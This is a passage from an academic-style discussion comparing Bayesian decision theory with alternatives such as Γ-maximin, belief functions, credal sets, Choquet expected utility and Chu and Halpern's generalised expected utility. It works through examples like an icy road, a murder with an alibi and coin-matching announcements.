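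Raiffa and Fellner reached different findings on whether people stand by such choices once they understand them. Raiffa reported that his subjects came to accept the axioms when he showed them another way to look at the problem. Fellner found that many very intelligent people did not, even after hearing both sides.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) offered subjects a choice between three bets. A bet on white had a known 49% chance of winning. The other two were bets on green and on yellow, from an urn that held only those colours in unknown proportions. No Bayesian would choose white, since at least one of green and yellow must have a probability of at least a half. Some subjects first watched two short videos. One explained that tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins half the time whatever is in the urn. The other explained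 that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed. Among subjects who had no coin option, 45% chose white without the videos and 58% after watching both. Among subjects who could also choose to have a third party toss a coin, 37% chose white without the videos and 23% after watching both.

These changes fit a rule like Γ-maximin, which allows white in the first case and forbids it in the second, but the evidence is not strong. Neither change in the choice of white was statistically significant at the usual level. Just 27% of the subjects who lacked the coin option and saw only the first video chose white, so the result depends on which explanations people hear. Among subjects who watched videos, 17% of those without the coin option said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3% of those with it.

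The earlier experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues gives another reason not to infer a rule from such choices. Its 27 subjects used the same urns, but had to say in advance how they would bet after seeing each possible result of two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn. The most popular plan was to bet on white if the two balls differed in colour. But betting on green after "green, yellow" and on yellow after "yellow, green" wins half the time in those cases, compared with 49% for white, whatever the urn contains. Eighteen subjects chose plans that some other plan beats in this way. Γ-maximin forbids such plans, as do the other standard models of ambiguity aversion. These subjects' choices therefore revealed neither a probability nor a credal set, and some of the subjects were probably just confused.

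### Measure or party to the dispute

Wise and Henrion don't treat Bayesian theory as neutral. When experts supply too few probabilities to determine a full distribution, Wise and Henrion fill the gaps with the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least information to what the experts said. They write that a calculus that leads to different results "will incur losses from violations" of Bayesian decision theory.

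In the road example, where the probability of ice lies between 0 and 0.2, the maximum-entropy value is 0.2, the one closest to one half. By that standard, the Γ-maximin chooser is right to take the train, but she loses 1.5 by preferring a sure 0.5 to a bet worth 2. If the right probability is 0.02, she is right to refuse the bet but loses 5.8 by taking the train. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no single probability will accept neither figure as a loss, because both assume that one probability is right, which is the point in dispute.

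A more modest use of Bayesian theory is to check whether any probability fits a set of choices, as Ellsberg did. The result is a mathematical fact, so both sides can accept it even if they disagree about whether choices that fit no probability are faulty.

Both sides also tend to accept that nobody should choose an act if another does better in every state, and the complete class theorem derives Bayesian choices from that principle. This is the best argument for giving probability a special status among the calculi, since it doesn't assume the sure-thing principle for unknown chances. But the theorem doesn't determine which probability to use, and a person's choices may fit a different one in each problem. It also assumes that random mixtures of acts are available and are valued by expected utility. A Γ-maximin chooser can accept all of this and still take the train in the morning and refuse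 the bet on ice in the afternoon, unless someone persuades her that she should have planned the two choices together.

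## Do equivalent decisions stay equivalent when evidence arrives?

A hearer who follows Smets's pignistic rule and a Bayesian who made the same choices after Fred's report can choose differently once new evidence arrives. If a second, independent informant as reliable as Fred also says that the road is clear, the hearer's odds against ice become 49 to 1, while a Bayesian who started from even odds reaches 81 to 1. Driving then has an expected utility of 8.8 for the hearer and about 9.3 for the Bayesian, so if the train has utility 9, the hearer takes it and the Bayesian drives.

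Wise and Henrion don't mention new evidence when they state their test. In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Smets (2013) says that comparing models of belief at a single moment is too restricted. Every such model has a static part, which describes a state of belief, and a dynamic part, which describes how to update it. He thinks the dynamic part is what makes belief functions original.

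### A murder and an alibi

Smets's best-known example of this dates from 1988. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 2013) discusses a version in which one of three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary, has killed Mr Jones on the orders of Big Boss. Big Boss tossed a fair coin to decide between a man and a woman. Nobody knows how he would have decided between Peter and Paul.

The evidence puts a weight of 1/2 on Mary and 1/2 on the set {Peter, Paul}. To bet, a detective who follows Smets splits the set's weight equally between the two men, which gives Mary a probability of 1/2 and each man 1/4. A Bayesian colleague with the same probabilities would accept the same bets.

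The detectives then learn that Peter was at a police station at the time of the murder. Under Dempster's rule of conditioning, the weight on each set moves to its members that are still possible, so all the weight on {Peter, Paul} goes to Paul. The Bayesian divides the probabilities of Mary and Paul by their sum, 3/4. A third detective, who started with every distribution that fits the coin toss, updates each by Bayes' theorem.

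| | Mary | Peter | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smets's follower and the Bayesian, before the alibi | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Smets's follower, after it | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The Bayesian, after it | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The detective with a set, after it | 1/2 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |

If someone now offers a £1 ticket on Mary for £0.60, the Bayesian buys it and Smets's follower does not.

The difference comes from what each detective assumes about Big Boss. Let t be the chance that he would have picked Peter if the coin had selected a man. Bayes' theorem gives

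P(Paul | not Peter) = ½(1 − t) / [½(1 − t) + ½] = (1 − t) / (2 − t)

When t is one half, this is 1/3, the Bayesian's answer. It reaches 1/2 only if t is zero, so after the alibi Smets's follower bets as though Big Boss had been certain to choose Paul over Peter. But before the alibi she would have paid £0.25 for a £1 ticket on Peter, which implies that t is one half. A Bayesian who updates by Bayes' theorem could match her bets before the alibi or after it, but not both.

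Smets denies that the number t exists unless Big Boss chose between the men by some random process. His example in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000) is a machine in which one circuit has failed. Circuits from one factory are green, and those from another are white or pink. A sensor shows that the failed circuit isn't pink. Smets thinks this is no reason to change one's belief about which factory made the circuit, because colour has nothing to do with failure. He would accept the Bayesian answer if someone had drawn a circuit at random.

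Voorbraak argues that the alibi does call for Bayesian updating. If an undercover agent had reported that Big Boss would always choose Paul over Peter, that would also rule out Peter, but the coin's chances would stay even because the report describes only how Big Boss chooses. The alibi concerns this particular murder, and the more likely Big Boss was to choose Peter over Paul, the more it counts against the coin having selected a man.

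Voorbraak then imagines that, after hearing of the alibi, the detectives read a different report, which states that Big Boss would have tossed a second fair coin to choose between the men. Everyone should now give Mary 2/3. But a detective who has already moved the whole half to Paul can't add the report to her current beliefs, because they rule out Peter while the report makes him as likely as Paul. She has to go back to her beliefs from before the alibi, add the report, and then condition. This is a strong argument against Dempster's answer here, since learning how Big Boss chose should make her earlier opinion more precise without contradicting it. It doesn't support the Bayesian's 1/3 for Paul without the report, because that figure assumes the second coin toss. Voorbraak favours the range from 0 to 1/2.

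The follower of Smets may also lose money. Suppose the police will soon establish whether Peter did it. Today she pays £8 for a ticket that pays £12 if Mary did it and is refunded if Peter did, because her current probabilities make such a bet worth two thirds of its prize. She also pays £1.50 for a ticket that pays £2 if Peter is innocent. If he is innocent, she collects the £2 and sells the ticket on Mary for £6, which is what it is then worth to her, so she has lost £1.50 overall. If he is guilty, she gets her £8 back but loses the £1.50 she paid for the second ticket.

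Smets claimed that the model is safe from Dutch books even without Bayesian updating. *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (Snow, 1998) disputes this. The loss above does depend on her being short-sighted. If she foresees that she will sell the ticket on Mary for £6, she won't pay £8 for it. But then her pignistic probabilities no longer determine which bets she accepts today, and her decisions no longer match the Bayesian's even before the alibi arrives.

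### One belief function for two kinds of evidence

The same problem can arise between two sets of probabilities. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, compares two experiments, each with two flips:

- Someone flips one coin twice. Its chance of heads is at least one half but otherwise unknown.
- Someone flips either a fair coin twice or a two-headed coin twice. The chance of each is unknown.

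Both experiments give every event the same lower and upper probabilities. For example, the probability of two heads is between 1/4 and 1, and the probability of two tails is between 0 and 1/4. The two experiments therefore have the same belief function, although their sets of distributions differ.

Black shows that a gamble can have negative expected value under every distribution for one experiment and positive expected value under some distributions for the other. One such gamble loses 0.1 on two heads, wins 1 on one head and one tail, and loses 2 on two tails. In the second experiment, the coin is either fair or two-headed, so the three outcomes that include a tail are equally likely and their payoffs cancel, leaving only the loss on two heads. In the first, the coin may have a 75% chance of heads, which makes the gamble worth about 0.19. E-admissibility therefore requires refusing the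 gamble in the second experiment but permits accepting it in the first. A rule that depends only on the belief function must treat the two experiments alike.

The difference between the two experiments is easier to see if the first flip lands tails. In the second experiment, where the coin is either fair or two-headed, tails shows that it is fair, so the chance of heads on the next flip is one half. In the first, where the coin's bias is unknown, the chance could be anything from one half to just below 1. Dempster's rule gives one half in both cases, which is correct for the second experiment but unjustified for the first.

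Black's result is a problem for anyone who treats a belief function as a summary of a set of probabilities. Smets rejects that reading, and complains that authors who adopt it often use Dempster's rule of conditioning without justifying the rule. On his own reading, the chooser in Black's two experiments knows something about real chances, and a belief function that records only the bounds leaves out part of what she knows.

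Recording only lower and upper probabilities can also lose the information that two things are independent. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) describes two independent coins, each with a chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. If someone records only the bounds on each event, learns that the first coin landed heads, and updates every distribution within those bounds, her range for the second coin's chance of heads widens to between 1/8 and 7/8.

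### News that makes an opinion less precise

Keeping the whole set of distributions avoids these losses, but it has a surprising effect. Someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a coin whose chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. The hearer sees neither result, so her probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. An announcer then tells her truthfully whether the two coins match.

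The probability of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 1/2 whatever p is. By Bayes' theorem,

P(fair coin heads | match) = ½p / ½ = p

P(fair coin heads | no match) = ½(1 − p) / ½ = 1 − p

Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, her new probability for the fair coin could be too, whichever announcement she hears. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives the reverse case, in which seeing how the fair coin landed widens the probability of a match from 1/2 to the whole range between 0 and 1.

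Before the announcement, a Γ-maximin chooser and a Bayesian who thinks both coins fair would each pay up to £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if the fair coin lands heads. After it, the Bayesian would still pay up to £0.50, but the Γ-maximin chooser would pay nothing. A follower of Smets would also still pay up to £0.50, because Dempster's rule leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

An older puzzle shows that the agreement between Dempster's rule and common sense is partly luck. A jailer will free one of three prisoners, chosen at random. Prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will not go free, and he names b. In *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013), Fagin and Halpern calculate that updating every distribution turns a's 1/3 chance of freedom into a range from 0 to 1/2, depending on how likely the jailer was to name b when he could have named either. Dempster's rule gives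 exactly 1/2, which they find "much more mysterious". That answer would be right if the jailer always named b when he had the choice.

Dilation looks less strange once one sees that the announcement ties the fair coin to the coin of unknown bias, so the hearer's ignorance about the second coin extends to the fair one. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* calls the effect arguably acceptable for this kind of reason. It also cites work by Grünwald and Halpern showing that a chooser may sometimes do better to ignore the news and act on her original probabilities. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies other ways to update that have the opposite effect and make an opinion more precise whatever the news is.

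Sets of probabilities can also fail to narrow when they should. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the hearer considers each value separately. After 99 tosses have landed heads, she still says the chance of heads on the next toss is either 1/3 or 2/3, because earlier tosses don't change the chance of heads under either value. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* considers this a more significant problem than dilation. A Bayesian who began by giving each bias a probability of one half would be almost certain of 2/3. The hearer could learn in the same way from a set of priors over the two biases, provided each prior gave both biases at least, say, a 10% chance, but she would need some reason for choosing that minimum.

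### Planning ahead and choosing step by step

Dilation affects what a Γ-maximin chooser does, depending on when she makes up her mind. Suppose that the announcer will say whether the coins match, and that the hearer will then choose between a sure 0.4 and a ticket worth 1 if the fair coin landed heads. The decision tree has two branches, "match" and "no match", with the same choice at the end of each. She could adopt any of four plans:

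| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, whatever the news | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ticket if the coins match, otherwise the sure 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.2 |
| Ticket if they don't match, otherwise the sure 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.5p | 0.2 |
| Sure 0.4, whatever the news | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If she chooses a plan in advance, Γ-maximin selects the ticket. If she waits for the announcement, the ticket's value could be as low as 0 on either branch, so she takes the sure 0.4. However the coins land, she ends up following a plan she had ranked below the ticket. As with the plan to drive and the ticket on ice, a low value on one branch is offset by a high value on the other until she learns which branch she is on.

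E-admissibility allows this reversal but doesn't force it. No value of p makes "sure 0.4, whatever the news" the best plan. Yet after "match" the sure amount is best if p is below 0.4, and after "no match" it is best if p is above 0.6, so the rule permits her to take it in either case.

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that rational behaviour in a decision tree should depend only on the consequences the chooser can bring about. In particular, a choice late in the tree should be the same as if the tree had begun at that point, and redrawing the tree as a list of plans should not change what is chosen. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements imply maximising expected utility. The Γ-maximin chooser violates them because she picks the ticket from the list of plans but the sure amount in the tree.

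Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this objection in 2009 to economists who treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. If the hearer foresees what she will do after the announcement, she would give up as much as 0.1 to choose before it, which means paying to avoid free information. If she sticks to her plan after the news, her choice depends on a branch of the tree she can no longer reach, which resembles letting sunk costs affect a decision. Al-Najjar and Weinstein considered both behaviours absurd and took this as evidence that Ellsberg's subjects were making mistakes.

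Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the hearer pays for commitment, not to avoid information for its own sake, since she would gladly hear the announcement if she could first commit herself to the ticket. She still values information, but it may be worth less to her than the commitment she loses by waiting. This explains her behaviour and shows that she can avoid the bad outcome by looking ahead. It doesn't fully answer the charge, because a Bayesian with fixed tastes never needs protection from her own later judgment.

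Another response is to restrict the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that Γ-maximin plans and step-by-step choices agree if the set includes every combination of an allowed probability for the news with allowed probabilities after each piece of news. In the example, the hearer's set would have to include a distribution that gives the fair coin a low chance of heads after both "match" and "no match". Before any news, the ticket's lowest value would then be 0, so she would plan to take the sure 0.4. But her probability of heads on the fair coin would also range from 0 to 1 before any news, although she knows the coin is fair.

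Brian Hill argued in 2020 that the dispute rests on the wrong decision tree. Consistency concerns plans, so the tree should show the contingencies the chooser herself envisages, which may differ from those an observer draws. If she never expected an announcement about matching, she had no plan for it that she could violate. On Hill's account, she turns down information only if accepting it would compromise other information she had expected to receive. This is convincing for unexpected news. But a chooser who does expect the announcement should include it in her tree, and Hill's argument then supports restrictions like Epstein and Schneider's, with the same awkward result for the fair coin.

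A comparison of Γ-maximin with a Bayesian rule must therefore specify the credal set, the utilities, and whether the chooser commits to a plan before the evidence arrives or decides afterwards. Given the same evidence, she matches a Bayesian who thinks both coins are fair only if she commits to a plan.

### What a piece of information is worth

Calculi that agree about acts may disagree about whether to seek information first, which is also a decision. For a Bayesian, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after receiving it minus the expected utility of choosing now. In the road example, suppose the hearer can get a perfectly reliable road report before she decides. She then drives if the road is clear and takes the train if it is icy, so her expected utility with the report is 10 − 7p, where p is now the probability of ice. A Bayesian who gives ice a probability of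 0.1 expects 9.3 with the report and 4 without it, so the report is worth 5.3. At a probability of 0.05, it is worth 2.65.

For a credal set, Iskandar distinguishes between the range of values information has for Bayesians whose probabilities are in the set and its value to someone who follows a particular decision rule. Suppose the hearer follows Γ-maximin and the probabilities of ice run from 0 to 0.2. The hearer is guaranteed an expected utility of 8.6 with the report and 3 without it, by taking the train, so the report is worth 5.6. The Bayesian values run from 0, when ice is impossible, to about 6.2, when the probability is 7/60 and a Bayesian without the report is indifferent between the options. The hearer's value lies within this range here, but Iskandar proves that it need not in other cases.

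Iskandar's counterexample has two states, about which the chooser knows nothing, and two treatments. The first treatment yields 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the second treatment does the reverse. A chooser who learns the state gets 1 for certain. Without that knowledge, a Γ-maximin chooser values each treatment at −1, its payoff in the state where it fails, so the information is worth 2 to her. It is worth at most 1 to a Bayesian, because someone who thinks the states equally likely values each treatment at 0, and anyone else values one of them more highly. No Bayesian can value both at −1, because no single distribution makes both certain to fail. If the Γ-maximin chooser can toss a fair coin to choose the treatment, her expected utility is 0 in either state, and the value of the information falls to 1.

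Iskandar also proves that information never has a negative value under Γ-maximin if the chooser evaluates plans in advance and may adopt one that ignores the information. In the tree with the two coins, "ticket, whatever the news" is such a plan. It is worth 0.5 with or without the announcement, so the announcement has a value of zero. If she had to choose differently on the two branches, her best plan would guarantee only 0.2, and the announcement would have a value of −0.3. If she decides after the news, its value is −0.1. Iskandar expects research commissioned by a health agency to have a value of at least zero, because the agency can normally ignore an inconclusive result.

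Iskandar applies the distinction to a standard model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The evidence allows several estimates of the treatment's effectiveness and patients' risks, and whether the treatment is worth using depends on which estimates one adopts. Resolving all the uncertainty is worth about £329 per patient under a single reference distribution. The Bayesian value ranges from about £84 to £514 across the credal set, and the value under Γ-maximin is about £189. If research is worthwhile only above £250 per patient, an agency using the reference distribution would pay for perfect information and one using Γ-maximin would not, even though the second agency's credal set includes the reference distribution.

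## Can a broader decision theory replace the Bayesian one as the common measure?

Savage's theorem recovers a single probability from choices that satisfy his axioms. In the 1980s, decision theorists began to prove similar theorems from weaker axioms. These can recover other representations of uncertainty, such as a non-additive measure or a set of probabilities, even from choices that no Bayesian would make. If one such theory covered probabilities, belief functions and credal sets alike, it might serve as the common measure that Wise and Henrion needed, without favouring the Bayesian side from the start.

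### What weaker axioms recover

Most of these theories use a framework that F. J. Anscombe and Aumann published in 1963. In each state, an act may yield a lottery with known chances, so one can mix two acts. For example, an even mixture of driving and the train is worth 6.5 on a clear road and −23.5 on an icy one. The Bayesian axiom of independence requires that a person who prefers f to g also prefer any mixture of f with a third act h to the same mixture of g with h.

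A Γ-maximin chooser violates this axiom when h is a hedge. After Fred's report she prefers the train to driving, but her preference reverses when each act is mixed evenly with a ticket worth 60 if there is ice. The same reversal occurred when a coin toss decided between travelling and the ticket.

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, allows for hedging by requiring independence only among comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if no state is better than another under one act and worse under the other. Driving is comonotonic with a ticket on "clear" but not with a ticket on "icy". From this axiom and some standard ones, Schmeidler derives a utility function and a unique measure ν that need not be additive. The value of an act is then its Choquet expectation, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. If the act's possible utilities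 are u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, this is

Choquet EU(f) = u₁ + Σ ν(the utility is at least uᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. To see how it works, suppose that a clear road may be dry or wet, and that driving is worth 10 if it is dry, 4 if it is wet and −50 if it is icy. The hearer's evidence puts a weight of 0.5 on "dry", 0.3 on "dry or wet" and 0.2 on all three states together. Using belief as ν, she calculates:

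1. Driving yields at least −50 for certain.
2. It yields a further 54 if the road is dry or wet. The belief in that event is 0.8, so this adds 43.2.
3. It yields a further 6 if the road is dry. The belief in that is 0.5, so this adds 3.

The total is −3.8, which is also the lower expected utility, 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 50. The two are always equal for belief functions, as Chu and Halpern point out in *Great Expectations. Part II*. But ν need not be a belief function. A hopeful chooser might have ν(clear) = 0.95 and ν(icy) = 0.15, which sum to 1.1. She would value driving in the original two-state problem at −50 + 0.95 × 60 = 7.

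A Choquet chooser resembles a Bayesian whose probabilities depend on how an act's outcomes rank across the states. In the example, the Choquet chooser values every act that is best on a dry road and worst on an icy one as if the probabilities of dry, wet and icy were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an act is best on ice and worst on a dry road, she values it as if the road were certain to be dry.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 derivation of Γ-maximin requires independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two acts must like any mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, she may prefer a coin toss between a bet on an event and a bet against it to either bet alone. The axioms imply that she applies Γ-maximin to a closed, convex set of probabilities, which is unique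 unless she is indifferent between all acts.

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) keeps independence and gives up completeness. A person prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in a set. Bewley also assumes inertia, which means that she leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. Suppose the hearer's probabilities of ice run from 0 to 0.2. If she normally takes the train, she will switch to driving only if the train's utility is below −2. If she normally drives, she will switch to the train only if its utility is above 10. These two thresholds reveal the limits of her set, but when the train's utility lies between them, she does what she normally does.

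| Theory | What it weakens | What choices recover |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing | One probability |
| Schmeidler | Independence, except among comonotonic acts | One non-additive measure |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Independence, except for mixtures with constant acts | A set, used through its worst case |
| Bewley | Completeness | A set, used through unanimity |

Each theorem is as precise as Savage's if the observer knows which theory the person follows. Schmeidler's theorem uses lotteries with known chances, which Savage's doesn't need, but in 1987 Gilboa proved a version of Schmeidler's theorem without them.

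### Wide uncertainty or a cautious attitude

In one experiment, 90 pedestrians in Berkeley said how much they would pay for bets on the future temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul, each with a prize of $100. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, report averages of about $41 for San Francisco and $25 for Istanbul. The pedestrians may have considered a wider range of probabilities for Istanbul, or they may have been more pessimistic about a similar range. Γ-maximin doesn't allow the second explanation, because it always values a bet at its lowest expected utility over the range.

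A more flexible rule applies the Hurwicz mixture to a credal set:

Value(f) = α · lowest EU(f) + (1 − α) · highest EU(f)

Here α measures the person's ambiguity attitude and the set measures her uncertainty. But α can compensate for the width of the set, just as it can for the uncommitted weight in a belief function. These three hearers arrive at the same values:

| Probability of ice | α | Driving | Ticket worth 1 if icy | Ticket worth 1 if clear |
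|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The first hearer is very unsure about the ice but only mildly cautious. The third has a fairly precise opinion and always assumes the worst. All three hearers agree on more than these three values. If a hearer's probability of ice ranges from l to h, the hearer values every act that is better on a clear road as if that probability were αh + (1 − α)l, and every act that is better on ice as if it were αl + (1 − α)h. These two numbers are 0.12 and 0.08 for all three hearers, so they make the same choice between any two acts whose outcomes depend only on whether the road is icy.

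When α is one half, the two numbers are equal, so a hearer whose set runs from 0 to 0.2 makes the same choices about ice as a Bayesian who gives ice a probability of 0.1.

Hartmann (2021) describes this multiplicity of representations as inherent in the model. It can persist with more than two states. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) considers three states, one of which has a known probability of a third, as red does in Ellsberg's urn. A chooser who allows anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls and has an α of 0.75 makes the same choices as one who allows only 15 to 45 and always assumes the worst. More generally, the maxmin model can explain the choices of anyone in this setting who puts at least as much weight on the worst case as on the best.

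### An attempt to separate them

Ghirardato and colleagues look for the preferences that hedging can't change. They call one act unambiguously preferred to another if the preference holds when the observer mixes both acts with any third act, in any proportion.

All three hearers prefer a sure 4 to driving, which they value at 2.8. The observer now mixes each option evenly with the ticket worth 60 on ice. The mixture with driving is worth 5 in either state. The mixture with the sure 4 is worth 2 on a clear road and 32 on an icy one, and the hearers value it at 2 + 30 × 0.08 = 4.4. They now prefer the mixture with driving, so their original preference wasn't unambiguous. If the sure amount is 6 instead, they prefer it to driving both before and after the mixing, because they value its mixture at 5.4.

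The hearers unambiguously prefer a sure amount to driving only if the amount is above 5.2, the expected utility of driving when ice has probability 0.08. They unambiguously prefer driving to any sure amount below 2.8, its expected utility when ice has probability 0.12. The test therefore recovers a credal set from 0.08 to 0.12.

Unambiguous preference satisfies independence but is usually incomplete, like preference in Bewley's theory, and a unique set of probabilities represents it in the same way. Ghirardato and colleagues call this set the person's perceived ambiguity. They prove that each act's value lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over the set. When these two differ, the value is a weighted average of them, and the weight on the lowest, from 0 to 1, is an index of ambiguity aversion. The index may vary from act to act, but it must be the same for two acts if their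 expected utilities rank the probabilities in the set in the same order. If two people have the same set and the same utilities, one is more averse to ambiguity than the other if her index is at least as high for every act whose lowest and highest expected utilities differ.

This is a real separation, since the definition of the set doesn't assume that the person dislikes ambiguity. But in the example the test gives all three hearers the narrow set and an index of 1. The first hearer would say that ice could have any probability up to 0.2 and that she isn't especially cautious, and the result would match neither claim. The test therefore selects one description of her without establishing which description is true.

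*The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2009) shows a more general difficulty. Ghirardato and colleagues have a further axiom for people whose index α is the same for every act. When there are finitely many states, a person who follows the α rule can satisfy all the axioms only if α is 0 or 1, which excludes a constant, moderate attitude. The axioms may allow one when the states are all the numbers between 0 and 1.

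Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. If a person is aware of ambiguity but never reacts to it, they attribute none to her, because she chooses as a Bayesian would. They don't consider this serious, since they are interested in the ambiguity that behaviour reflects. They are more concerned that people also violate independence when they know all the chances, because the test then attributes those violations to ambiguity and makes the set too wide.

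One way out is to collect evidence besides choices. Without the axiom of caution, the set behind a person's actions in the theory of Gilboa and colleagues may be smaller than the set behind the preferences she can justify to others. The first hearer could say that she could justify driving only if the train were worth −2 or less, which gives a highest probability of 0.2. An observer who knew this and the lower limit of 0 could calculate her α from her choices. But this relies on what she says she could justify, and Wise and Henrion wanted to compare calculi by decisions alone.

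### A theory that fits every chooser

The theories so far keep numerical utilities and some form of averaging, which possibility measures may not support. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern drop both requirements. They represent belief by a plausibility measure, which gives each event a value from an ordered scale. The impossible event has the lowest value, the certain event has the highest, and an event is at least as plausible as any part of it. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable. Probabilities, possibility measures, ranking functions and sets of probabilities can all take this form. Utilities may also be of any kind, such as "good" and "terrible".

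An operation ⊗ combines a plausibility with a utility, as multiplication does in expected utility, and an operation ⊕ pools the results, as addition does. The generalised expected utility of an act is

GEU(f) = ⊕ Pl(f yields x) ⊗ x

where the pooling runs over the act's possible utilities x. The operations have to satisfy only a few conditions. For example, the order of pooling must not matter, and a certain outcome must be worth its own utility.

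For a credal set with two distributions, the plausibility of an event can be a pair of probabilities, and the value of an act is then a pair of expected utilities. If the probability of ice is either 0 or 0.2, driving is worth ⟨10, −2⟩ and the train ⟨3, 3⟩. Bewley's unanimity rule compares both members of the pairs and leaves the two acts unranked, while Γ-maximin compares only the smaller members and ranks the train higher. The two rules share the plausibilities, the utilities and both operations, and differ only in how they order the resulting values.

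Chu and Halpern prove that generalised expected utility can represent every preference relation, even one that is incomplete or cyclic. Their short proof uses each outcome as its own utility and each event as its own plausibility. The operation ⊗ pairs every state in an event with the outcome, and ⊕ collects the pairs into one set. The value of driving is then a list of what driving yields in each state. They then rank these lists exactly as the person ranks the acts.

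The representation fits because it copies her preferences, so it doesn't explain them. It isn't unique either, even for a person who satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Chu and Halpern show that, for a given list of acts, one plausibility measure and one pair of operations can represent every preference relation, with only the utilities varying. State-dependent utility already allows some trade-off between probability and utility, but here utilities alone can account for every difference in preference, so nothing about a person's beliefs can be inferred from her choices.

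The theorem has one condition, which is that the modeller must describe the outcomes fully enough to distinguish any two acts that the agent ranks differently. Suppose Alice has a red umbrella and a blue one, and the model distinguishes only "getting wet" from "staying dry". Carrying either umbrella then has the same outcome in every state. If she prefers the red one, no generalised expected utility fits her preferences until the modeller describes the outcomes more fully.

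Chu and Halpern anticipate the objection that their theory is too general to guide anyone. They reply that its generality is "a feature, not a bug", because they want a framework for studying decision rules rather than another rule.

### Putting the postulates back

The framework becomes informative when one adds constraints. Chu and Halpern match Savage's first six postulates to conditions on the values of acts, and a modeller can impose any selection of these conditions. Complete and transitive preferences correspond to a complete and transitive ordering of the values. The sure-thing principle corresponds to cancellation. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing what those states contribute to both values must not change which value is higher. Chu and Halpern prove this correspondence for additive problems, in which ⊕ can combine the contributions of separate events.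 Problems with pairs of probabilities are additive, but those with belief functions generally aren't.

Suppose that the road is clear with probability 0.8, and that the other 0.2 belongs entirely to ice or entirely to a closure, though the hearer doesn't know which. If the road is closed, she gets stranded whichever option she chose, because the train is cancelled too. The first member of each pair below assumes that the 0.2 belongs to the closure, and the second that it belongs to ice:

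| Utility of being stranded | Driving | Train | Γ-maximin | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⟨8, −2⟩ | ⟨2.4, 3⟩ | Train | Unranked |
| −50 | ⟨−2, −2⟩ | ⟨−7.6, 3⟩ | Drive | Unranked |

Making the closure worse lowers both first members by 10. This reverses the Γ-maximin choice even though the change is the same for driving and the train, so Γ-maximin violates cancellation. Unanimity satisfies cancellation but leaves the acts unranked in both cases, so it violates completeness. Expected utility under any single probability satisfies both axioms. The two ways of using a credal set therefore differ in which axiom they give up.

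Chu and Halpern also ask when generalised expected utility can reproduce a whole decision rule without changing the beliefs and utilities that go into it. It can for Γ-maximin but not for Choquet expected utility. Suppose there are three states, and a belief function puts all its weight on the set containing the first two. One act yields 1, 2 and 3 in the respective states, and another yields 3, 2 and 1. Each state has belief 0 on its own, so every utility has the same plausibility under both acts, and their generalised expected utilities must be equal. But the Choquet expectation is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second.

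Generalised expected utility reproduces the Choquet choices exactly if one first replaces the belief function with the set of probabilities consistent with it. Chu and Halpern regard the belief function and the set as related but different beliefs, because the set may leave unranked two events that the belief function ranks. By Wise and Henrion's test, a Choquet chooser with the belief function and a Γ-maximin chooser with the set are equivalent, because they make the same decisions. Generalised expected utility can represent both this equivalence and the difference in beliefs.

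### What each restriction costs

The unrestricted framework fails as a common measure because no choice could ever count against a hypothesis about someone's beliefs. Requiring completeness would let some choices do so, but would exclude Bewley's theory, maximality and E-admissibility. Requiring cancellation would exclude Γ-maximin, and requiring uncertainty aversion would exclude Hurwicz choosers who lean towards the best case. Imposing all of Savage's postulates would bring back the single probability, and with it Bayesian decision theory, whose neutrality was in doubt.

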